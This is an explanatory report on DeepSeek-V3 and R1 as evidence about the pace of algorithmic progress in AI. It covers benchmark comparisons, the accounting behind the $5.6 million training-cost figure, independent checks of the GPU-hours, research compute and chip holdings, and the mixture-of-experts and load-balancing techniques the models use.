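# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as evidence about the pace of algorithmic progress

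## What did DeepSeek release, and why was it read as evidence about AI progress?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023, and High-Flyer owns and funds it. The company develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It publishes the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run the models.

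DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with two models. It announced V3, a general chat model, on 26 December 2024. R1, a reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The company put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, far below the sums people associated with American models of similar ability. Within weeks, observers were arguing over whether AI training had suddenly become more efficient or was still getting cheaper at its usual rate.

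### The two models and how DeepSeek trained them

Work on the two models overlapped. DeepSeek (2024) dates a preview called R1-Lite to 20 November 2024, a month before V3. V3's parameters appeared online on 25 December with no announcement or documentation, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. The technical paper came a day later.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), a design called a mixture of experts (MoE). DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 US export rules.

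In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, V3 learned to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This took a little under two months. A much smaller round of further training then turned the model into a chat assistant.

DeepSeek made R1 by adding a large reinforcement learning (RL) phase to the pretrained version of V3. In this phase, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial model, R1-Zero, which went through this phase alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the phase.

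Specialists noticed V3 at once, but R1 drew the wider public's attention. DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model OpenAI had first previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1 (VentureBeat, *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*). By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% that day. The $5.6 million figure circulated with the news about R1, although it covers only V3 and not the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

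### V3's scores against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared V3 with the leading American chat models of the time, including the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
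| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software projects | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions in English | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

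V3, GPT-4o and Claude score about the same on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. V3 is well ahead in mathematics. In software engineering it beats GPT-4o but trails Claude by about nine points. It comes last of the three on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to using more training tokens for Chinese, and V3 leads on a Chinese counterpart of the test, with 64.8 against 59.3 for GPT-4o and 51.3 for Claude.

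DeepSeek ran all these tests itself. Before releasing V3, it also trained the model partly on solutions written by an internal version of R1. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. When DeepSeek did the same with an older model, V2.5, its MATH-500 score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 and its answers roughly doubled in length. Some of V3's lead over GPT-4o in mathematics therefore probably comes from a reasoning model's help rather than from efficient pretraining.

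In a cleaner test, the researchers compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had published, using the version of each model from immediately after pretraining. V3 scored 87.1 to Llama's 84.4 on MMLU and 61.6 to 49.0 on a mathematics test. The two were almost equal at predicting text, with Llama slightly better (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548, where lower is better).

### Compute, scaling laws and algorithmic progress

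Llama makes a useful comparison because Meta disclosed how much computing it used. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use the standard approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For an MoE model the parameters that count are the ones at work on each token. That makes V3's pretraining about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its 405 billion parameters on every token and saw about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as much. Chip time gives the same ratio. Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, set V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour) beside Llama's 30.84 million.

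More compute generally buys a better model, and researchers have found the relationship regular enough to write down as scaling laws. The version from which Ho and colleagues start is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and E is a floor that scaling cannot get below. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Each shrinks as N or D grows, but by less and less, so equal improvements require larger and larger increases in N or D.

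Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better methods and data rather than better chips. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. In their model, a better algorithm lets a developer reach the loss that would have required a larger model and more text under the old method. They measure gains from pretraining only, so their measure covers V3 but excludes most of what distinguishes R1 from it.

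Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* puts the same idea in dollars. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek. He asks the reader to imagine that a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If somebody then finds a method that needs half the compute for the same result, which Amodei calls a 2x compute multiplier, the whole curve of capability against cost shifts. Solving 40% of the tasks now costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and solving 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million.

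Amodei says the leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes find 2x ones, and rarely find 10x ones. These gains compound, so three of 1.2x and one of 2x come to about 3.5x if they do not overlap. He adds that new chip generations also shift his curve. A fall in dollar cost can therefore reflect cheaper hardware as well as algorithmic progress, while a count of operations excludes the effect of hardware prices.

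### A break, or a point on the curve

Willison's first reaction to V3 is an example of how people read it as a break from the trend. V3 scored close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks, with a tenth or less of the training compute of a comparable open model. He concluded that developers could now train a "frontier-class model" for under $6 million, though he specified that he meant the frontier of 2024.

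Amodei saw V3 as "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". The cost of training a model to a given level of ability had been falling for years, by his guess about fourfold a year. V3 came out months after the American models it was trying to match and was still somewhat worse than they were. On this view, V3 was no cheaper than the earlier rate would predict for its date and capability, and what was new was that a Chinese company was the first to reach that point.

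AI forecasts depend on assumptions about the rate of algorithmic progress as well as how much compute developers will buy, and small differences in that rate compound quickly. If the cost of training a capability falls fourfold a year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in two years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will be $1 million, which many more organisations could afford. Forecasters would have needed to raise their assumed rate only if V3 was more efficient than the existing trend predicted. Amodei said V3 did not change his own forecast, which already assumed savings of this kind. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

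V3 bears less directly on chip demand, which depends on both how efficient training becomes and what developers do with the savings. V3 was evidence only about efficiency. Investors who sold Nvidia shares seem to have inferred that cheaper training means fewer chips. Amodei argued instead that developers put every saving into training a more capable model, for the same money or more, because greater capability is so valuable. If he is right, even a real jump in efficiency need not reduce demand.

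US export policy is based on the idea that restricting China's supply of advanced chips restricts its AI. If better engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, the restrictions achieve less than their supporters hoped. Amodei argued that American companies were making the same efficiency gains on schedule, so the country with more chips would still have the advantage. He therefore wanted the controls kept and enforced well. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 came out, so his reading of V3 also suited a position he already held.

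### Cheap run, cheap company, faster progress

Much of the public argument treated three different claims as one. Amodei quotes and rejects the popular version, that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. That version compares the price of a single training run with something closer to the total spending of whole companies.

The claim of low cost covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek reported that run's GPU-hours and converted them into dollars at an assumed rental price. Outsiders can check the model's size but, as Amodei points out, have to take the number of training tokens on trust. The right comparison is with another developer's final run. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at "a few $10M's", which would make V3 several times cheaper, not hundreds of times.

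The claim that DeepSeek was cheap as a company covers its staff, chips, experiments and failed runs as well as the model's training run. DeepSeek's researchers did not make this claim, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its cost figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Bank of America nonetheless called the figure "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei, citing a report he could not confirm, thought DeepSeek might own 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. A company can spend that much and still train one model for little money, so evidence of a large budget does not refute the claim that the training run was cheap.

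Neither a cheap training run nor a company with low costs is enough to show that progress sped up, because steadily falling costs will eventually produce a surprisingly cheap model without any acceleration. The kind of progress also matters. Frontier progress consists of efficiency gains that let the leading developers reach new capabilities. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another developer already has, and V3 was an example of this on most of the tests above.

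A later developer may also get help that earlier developers did not have. Guo and colleagues say that they added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining text, which came from web pages and e-books, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours is not enough to show that the pace of progress changed. That would also require the training compute of an earlier model with the same abilities, the time between that model and V3, and the rate at which the compute requirement had been falling before.

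## What does the $5.6 million figure count, and is it believable?

The $5.6 million figure comes from the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek's researchers split V3's training into three stages, gave the GPU-hours for each, and multiplied them by $2, the hourly rent they assumed for an H800.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
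| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining makes up 96% of the hours. According to DeepSeek, each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. Multiplying 180,000 by the 14.8 trillion tokens used gives exactly the reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers probably calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up the hours the cluster ran. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to broken hardware. They say that training was stable and that they never had to repeat work from an earlier saved copy of the model, so the missing hours are probably few.

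Pretraining used passages of up to about 4,000 tokens. Context extension then trained V3 to handle longer ones, with 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000. These steps covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number in pretraining. Each token took about five times as many GPU-hours as in pretraining, partly because a model does more work per token when it has a longer passage to refer back to.

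By this accounting, post-training, the stage that turned V3 into a chat assistant, cost only $10,000. The table leaves out the compute used to train the internal version of R1 that helped train V3. It also leaves out the later reinforcement learning that produced the public R1, a stage whose cost DeepSeek put at $294,000.

The total also excludes, in the researchers' words, "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with one component removed or changed to see how much that component contributes.

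### The $2 rent

The $5.6 million total is hypothetical. DeepSeek did not rent the servers, and the total covers only one of its training runs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*.

Other analysts have used different prices. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes $1.50 to $3.00 an hour as a reasonable range for the chips that Chinese developers used in 2024 and 2025. At those prices, V3's hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The computer scientist William Press assumed $10,000 per chip per year, or about $1.14 an hour, which gives $3.2 million.

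The choice of price therefore changes the total by less than a factor of three. It does not affect the GPU-hours, so they are the better number to test.

### Are the GPU-hours plausible?

After R1 came out, some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real training costs. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, checked this by working out how much computation V3's training required and whether the reported chips could have done it in the reported time.

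By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

The chips ran for a combined 2.664 million hours, or 9.6 billion seconds. Erdil took an H800's top speed to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for most of the work. At that speed, the chips could have done 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The run needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 23% of that maximum. Engineers call this share the model FLOP utilisation.

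Erdil had to guess which version of the H800 DeepSeek owned, and he assumed the PCIe version. DeepSeek's engineers later published details showing that it was the faster SXM version. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each chip averaged 385 trillion operations a second, or 38.9% of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. That implies a 16-bit top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, which 8-bit arithmetic in theory doubles. Measured against the 8-bit top speed, Erdil's 23% falls to about 17%.

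Zhao and colleagues also count slightly more work per token, 250 billion operations against 222 billion from the approximation. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and the share of top speed to between 19% and 20%. Even that share slightly understates how well DeepSeek used its chips, because V3 did some of its arithmetic at higher precision, where the chips are slower.

All of these percentages are unremarkable. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining other Chinese models. If DeepSeek had left out a large part of its hours, the reported hours would imply suspiciously high utilisation. The SXM version at full speed would have needed at least 460,000 hours for 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that many.

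Erdil thought the low percentage raised the opposite question of why the run had been so expensive, and he attributed the expense to V3's mixture-of-experts design. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 "experts", blocks of parameters that DeepSeek spread over 64 chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data. Erdil estimated that delivering tokens to their experts would mean moving about 10²⁰ bytes over the run. If all of it had gone over the network between servers, this would have taken about 11 days. Sending the results back and repeating the exchange for the backward half of training would raise this to more than the 55 days the whole run took. DeepSeek kept the traffic manageable by overlapping it with computation and by limiting how many servers each token could visit. The H800's slower links made the problem worse than it would have been on an H100.

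Some people doubted the total because V3 seemed too good for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, took about twice as much compute and scores well below V3. Erdil attributes the gap to algorithmic progress, since Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's design improvements. The objection holds only if the compute needed for a given score stays roughly fixed, which is the point in dispute.

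Erdil found no evidence of under-reporting. His check can catch a figure that is too low to be possible, but it can't catch a company that used more GPU hours than it reported if the reported hours were enough for the work.

### A check with a different formula

Press made a separate estimate in November 2025. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, starts from the layout of a standard language model instead of its parameter count. His formula amounts to

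operations ≈ D × L × d × (36d + 6n)

where D is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers in the model (61 for V3), d the number of values the model uses to represent each token (7,168), and n the length of the passages it trains on. The 36d term covers the work done with the model's parameters. The 6n term covers attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the passage, and it grows with the passage length.

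Press estimated that training on 14.8 trillion tokens, in passages of 32,000 tokens, took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which he converted to about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. DeepSeek had reported 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million. Press called the agreement "remarkably good" and attributed the difference in dollars to the lower price he used for computing.

The agreement is looser than it looks. Press counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Erdil and DeepSeek count two. Press also assumes that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, but according to the technical report pretraining used about 4,000. Correcting the passage length lowers his result to 1.8 × 10²⁴, and counting multiplications and additions separately raises it to 3.7 × 10²⁴. This matches DeepSeek's count of operations almost exactly, but the GPU-hours now match less well.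 Press assumed chips that perform 300 trillion operations a second, and at that speed 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations take about 3.4 million hours. DeepSeek's engineers say their chips ran faster, which closes the gap, but this relies on DeepSeek's own measurement.

So the formula supports the number of operations better than it supports the number of hours. Press concluded that DeepSeek's design does not escape the known scaling laws. A model with as many active parameters and as much training text as V3 should cost about what DeepSeek said it cost. V3 performed unusually well for a model of that cost, but counting operations cannot test this.

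### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Erdil checked the model's size from the settings file that DeepSeek published with the parameters. V3 has 58 layers with experts, each containing 256 experts to choose from, and each expert has three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

About 17 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters work on every token. The other 654 billion are divided among experts, and each token uses 8 experts in every 256, or about 20 billion parameters. Together these make up the 37 billion that DeepSeek reports as active, so that number in Erdil's multiplication is reliable. Of the other two numbers, the factor of 6 is also reliable because it is a general property of this kind of training.

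The third, the number of training tokens, cannot be worked out from the published parameters, but some indirect evidence supports 14.8 trillion. Erdil thought it in line with other models of this scale, and it is close to the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's documents also agree with one another. The technical report describes training steps of 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens each, or 63 million tokens a step. Zhao and colleagues, writing months later, report that a step took 19.9 seconds and that the daily total was 272.8 billion tokens. These figures are consistent, and at that daily rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the reported GPU-hours. A false token count would have needed several other false numbers to match it. However, DeepSeek wrote both documents, so their consistency cannot show that the account is true.

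Press offered another argument, based on the rule of thumb that developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter. For V3's 671 billion parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the reported number. But it is unclear whether the rule should apply to all of those parameters. For the 37 billion active ones, it gives only 0.74 trillion, so the match is weak evidence.

DeepSeek also had a motive to present a small number. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, made this point in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He wrote that a Chinese company under export controls would naturally rather advertise how much it does with little than how big its cluster is, and that he would probably do the same. He did not take this as a reason to doubt the GPU-hours, and he considered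 V3 very efficient for its compute.

An error in the token count would have to be large to change the conclusion that V3 was much cheaper to train than Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open American model. If V3 had seen 30 trillion tokens, about double the reported number, pretraining would have cost about $11 million and taken about 5.4 million GPU-hours, still less than a fifth of the hours Meta used for Llama.

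### Experiments and failed ideas

The largest omission from the $5.6 million, which DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge, is the research before the final run. According to Zhao and colleagues, testing every idea on a full-size model would have cost too much, so the team tried each one extensively on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined everything in a single full run.

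One of these tests is documented well enough to estimate its size. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tried them on two earlier designs, one with 16 billion parameters and one with about 230 billion, over roughly a trillion tokens. The accuracy loss compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. Zhao and colleagues put the work for the larger design at 155 billion operations per token, so a trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 4% of V3's pretraining. If the 8-bit run and the 16-bit run needed for comparison both covered the full trillion tokens, together they used about 8% as many operations as V3's pretraining.

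V3 combined several new techniques, each with its own trials. Lambert estimated that pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute in the reported figure, which at the same $2 an hour is about $11 million to $22 million. He based this on how laboratories normally work, not on anything DeepSeek disclosed. Laboratories may do thousands of runs on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then a smaller number with more data, so that they rarely waste a full-size run. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on the post-training method for one release, Tülu 3.

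Company accounts give a second way to estimate the share. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of language models, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of training the models each company released. They estimated the training cost from the number of operations each model needed and an assumed utilisation and rent. For OpenAI they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

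| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never released. The pattern holds for companies of very different sizes in two countries, so OpenAI was probably not a special case in 2024.

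The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving it out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is an understatement because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for computing but not the cost of its own machines, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more than a final run does, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

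If DeepSeek resembled these companies, V3's $5.6 million would imply total research compute of about $25 million to $58 million. Lambert's multiples give about $17 million to $28 million, including the final run. Both methods are rough, and the company shares cover a year's work on several models, while DeepSeek also released other models in 2024. Still, the research compute behind V3 was probably worth tens of millions of dollars, which is several times the reported figure but far below the billions that some accounts claim DeepSeek really spent.

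### DeepSeek's chips

Those larger sums describe the hardware DeepSeek owns. The best-known estimate is from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip made for China. They estimated about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, plus orders for many more H20s. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million, presumably over several years.

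The reported number of DeepSeek's chips changed as it spread. Lambert cited estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalents", a unit based on an older, slower chip. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, then corrected this to 50,000 Hopper chips of mixed types. Patel and colleagues make the same correction. The mix matters because it included H20s, which Amodei noted are less efficient for training. Only about 20,000 of the 50,000 were H100s or H800s, and some of the rest may still have been on order when V3 was in training.

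Some of these figures are more certain than others. Patel and colleagues say they are confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. The $1.6 billion estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, a paid product, so outsiders cannot easily check its assumptions. Amodei took the count of 50,000 chips from the same reporting and supplied only a price, so his figure of about $1 billion for them is not fully independent. If the count is wrong, both the $1.6 billion and the $1 billion are wrong.

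Even if the count is correct, it does not measure what DeepSeek spent on V3. DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, share the chips, which are not all in one place. High-Flyer uses some of them for trading, and DeepSeek also uses them for research and to answer users' questions. Training V3 occupied 2,048 chips for about 57 days. That is about 4% of the chips in a fleet of 50,000, and less than 1% of the chip-hours such a fleet could supply in a year.

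A cluster costs much more to buy than to use for one training run. Lambert gives a market price of about $30,000 for an H100. If H800s cost about the same, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster cost around $60 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network connecting such a cluster costs about $4,400 per chip, or $9 million, which is more than the whole reported cost of training V3. But DeepSeek still had the chips and the network when the run ended. Rent spreads the purchase price over the years the hardware lasts, and the V3 run took less than two months.

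SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure wrong, comparing it to presenting one part of a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but not of the technical report.

### Which comparisons are like for like

The estimates above measure four different things, and the table compares each with the closest American figure. The Llama 3.1 405B figure is Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours multiplied by DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

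| Cost measure | DeepSeek | American figure | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run at rental price | $5.6 million for V3 | "A few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Amodei); about $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, although Amodei gives no exact number |
| All research compute | No published figure; perhaps $17 million to $58 million for V3 | About $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024 (Denain and Wu) | No, this sets one model against a year's work on many |
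| Hardware owned | More than $500 million, perhaps $1.6 billion (Patel and colleagues); about $1 billion (Amodei) | Two to three times as many chips at the major companies (Amodei) | Roughly, but the chip types differ and DeepSeek shares its chips |
| Whole company for a year | About $500 million (Interconnects) | Approaching or above $10 billion on AI at the largest companies (Interconnects) | Roughly, but both are loose estimates |

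Lambert estimated DeepSeek's spending as a whole company. He reasoned that its computing must cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, and he thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, though he warned that he knew little about the cost of doing business in China. On these figures, DeepSeek spent perhaps a twentieth of what the largest American companies did, but those companies were also doing much more than training one model.

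Only the cost of the final run bears directly on algorithmic progress. If DeepSeek had owned ten times as many chips, or paid its staff twice as much, training V3 would still have taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dollar costs also reflect hardware prices, and GPU-hours depend on how fully the engineers use the chips. If DeepSeek had run its chips at 40% of top speed instead of 20%, training would have taken half the GPU-hours but the same number of operations. So researchers who measure algorithmic progress prefer to count operations where they can.

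Leaving out experiments is fair if they are left out for every model, but it can still flatter a company that experiments heavily to make its final run cheap. DeepSeek's trials of 8-bit training, for example, used a few per cent of V3's operations, none of which appears in the table of costs. They let DeepSeek do much of the final run on arithmetic that is in theory twice as fast. V3 also learned from R1's solutions in post-training, which improved its mathematics at almost no recorded cost. Neither is large enough to explain the elevenfold gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but they show that the cost of a final run depends partly on work done elsewhere.

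Research compute matters for a separate question, how much it costs to find a better method. Evidence from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that companies spend several times as much on finding out what works as on using it. Patel and colleagues say that one of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way of reducing the memory a model needs while it generates text, took a team several months. V3's cheap final run is not evidence that discoveries like this have become cheaper.

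Once somebody has published a method, though, others can use it without repeating the search. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could match their results for a fraction of the original cost. Lambert thought it would take a few years before others could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million, because DeepSeek had released the model and a detailed report but not its training data or full training code. If DeepSeek had released those too, he wrote, the quoted cost would have been true at face value.

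If followers save on experiments, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax uses 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would be one way to avoid experiments. Z.ai, at 12.3%, is close to OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider data from three companies, with wide margins of error, too little to settle the question.

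## Which techniques made V3 cheap, and how new were they?

DeepSeek combined about half a dozen techniques in V3. Some are algorithmic progress because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Others only cut GPU-hours by making each chip do more operations per hour. A few make the finished model cheaper to run, which has no effect on the $5.6 million training cost.

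### Mixture of experts

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. An ordinary, or dense, model has one such network per layer and uses all of it on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

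V3's MoE layers add one shared expert, which every token uses, to the 256 routed experts from which the router picks 8. The router gives each expert a score

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

where u is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token at that point and e_i is a list of the same length that the model has learned for expert i. The product u · e_i is large when the two lists point the same way, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The model picks the 8 highest scores, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them as weights when it sums the chosen experts' outputs. It then adds the output of the shared expert.

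V3 saves computation because all 671 billion of its parameters count towards how much it can store, but only the 37 billion active for each token require computation. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 394 billion for a dense model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Google had applied them to very large language models by 2020 in GShard. DeepSeek's contribution came in January 2024, when Dai, Deng and colleagues argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that existing designs had too few experts, often 8 or 16 with one or two active per token, so each expert had to cover unrelated material and several learned the same common knowledge. They split each expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which allows far more combinations for the same computation. Choosing 2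 experts from 16 gives 120 combinations, while choosing 8 from 64 gives about 4.4 billion. They also set aside shared experts for common knowledge, an idea whose prototype they credit to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues.

To test the design, they trained small models on the same 100 billion tokens. The last column gives each model's loss on the Pile, a standard collection of text.

| Model | Operations per 2,000 tokens (trillions) | Loss |
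|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch Transformer (one expert per token) | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard (two experts per token) | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times larger | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| Dense model with as many parameters as DeepSeekMoE | 24.6 | 1.806 |

DeepSeekMoE matched the enlarged GShard with about a quarter fewer operations, a compute multiplier of roughly 1.35x over earlier MoE designs. It also matched a dense model of the same total size with less than a fifth of the operations. The dense comparison overstates the saving, because Dai and colleagues gave that model unusually large feed-forward networks to estimate the best result an MoE model of that size could reach.

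A fairer test compared a DeepSeekMoE model with 16 billion parameters to DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, both trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The MoE model needed 40.5% of the operations, a multiplier of about 2.5x. It was slightly better at predicting text and clearly better at trivia questions (64.8 against 59.7), but worse on MMLU (45.0 against 48.2) and on C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart (40.6 against 45.0). In a preliminary run at 145 billion parameters, the design performed about as well as a dense 67-billion-parameter model while using 28.5% of the operations, or perhaps only 18.2%. That is a multiplier of 3.5x to 5.5x, so the advantage seems to grow with size.

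The ablations give stronger evidence for smaller experts than for a shared expert. Results improved each time the number of experts rose, from 16 to 32 and then to 64. Using one, two or four shared experts made almost no difference. When the researchers switched off the shared expert in a trained model and activated one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which they took as proof that shared experts are irreplaceable. But this model had learned to rely on its shared expert, and a model trained without one would presumably have adapted.

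### Balancing the load with a bias

Without correction, a router tends to send too much of the text to a few experts, and the others get too little training. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips, so chips holding rarely used experts also sit idle while the busy ones finish. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, which adds a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty has to be strong enough to balance the experts, but a strong penalty interferes with learning to predict text.

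Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, published a different method in August 2024, and V3 uses it. Each expert has a bias b_i, which starts at zero. The router picks the 8 experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i but still weights their outputs by s_i alone. After every training step, the system counts the tokens that each expert received and applies the rule

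b_i ← b_i + γ × sign(average count − count of expert i)

so an expert with too many tokens loses γ and one with too few gains γ. DeepSeek set γ to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens of V3's pretraining and to zero for the last 500 billion. With 8 of 256 experts active, the average expert in a layer should receive about 2 million of the 63 million tokens in a full step. One that received 2.1 million would start the next step with its bias 0.001 lower.

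The rule uses counts from the step just finished because balancing the experts across the whole current passage would let later words influence where the router sends earlier ones. The model could then learn to infer the next word from its own routing. Wang and colleagues identify this leak in Expert Choice, a rival method that balances the experts perfectly.

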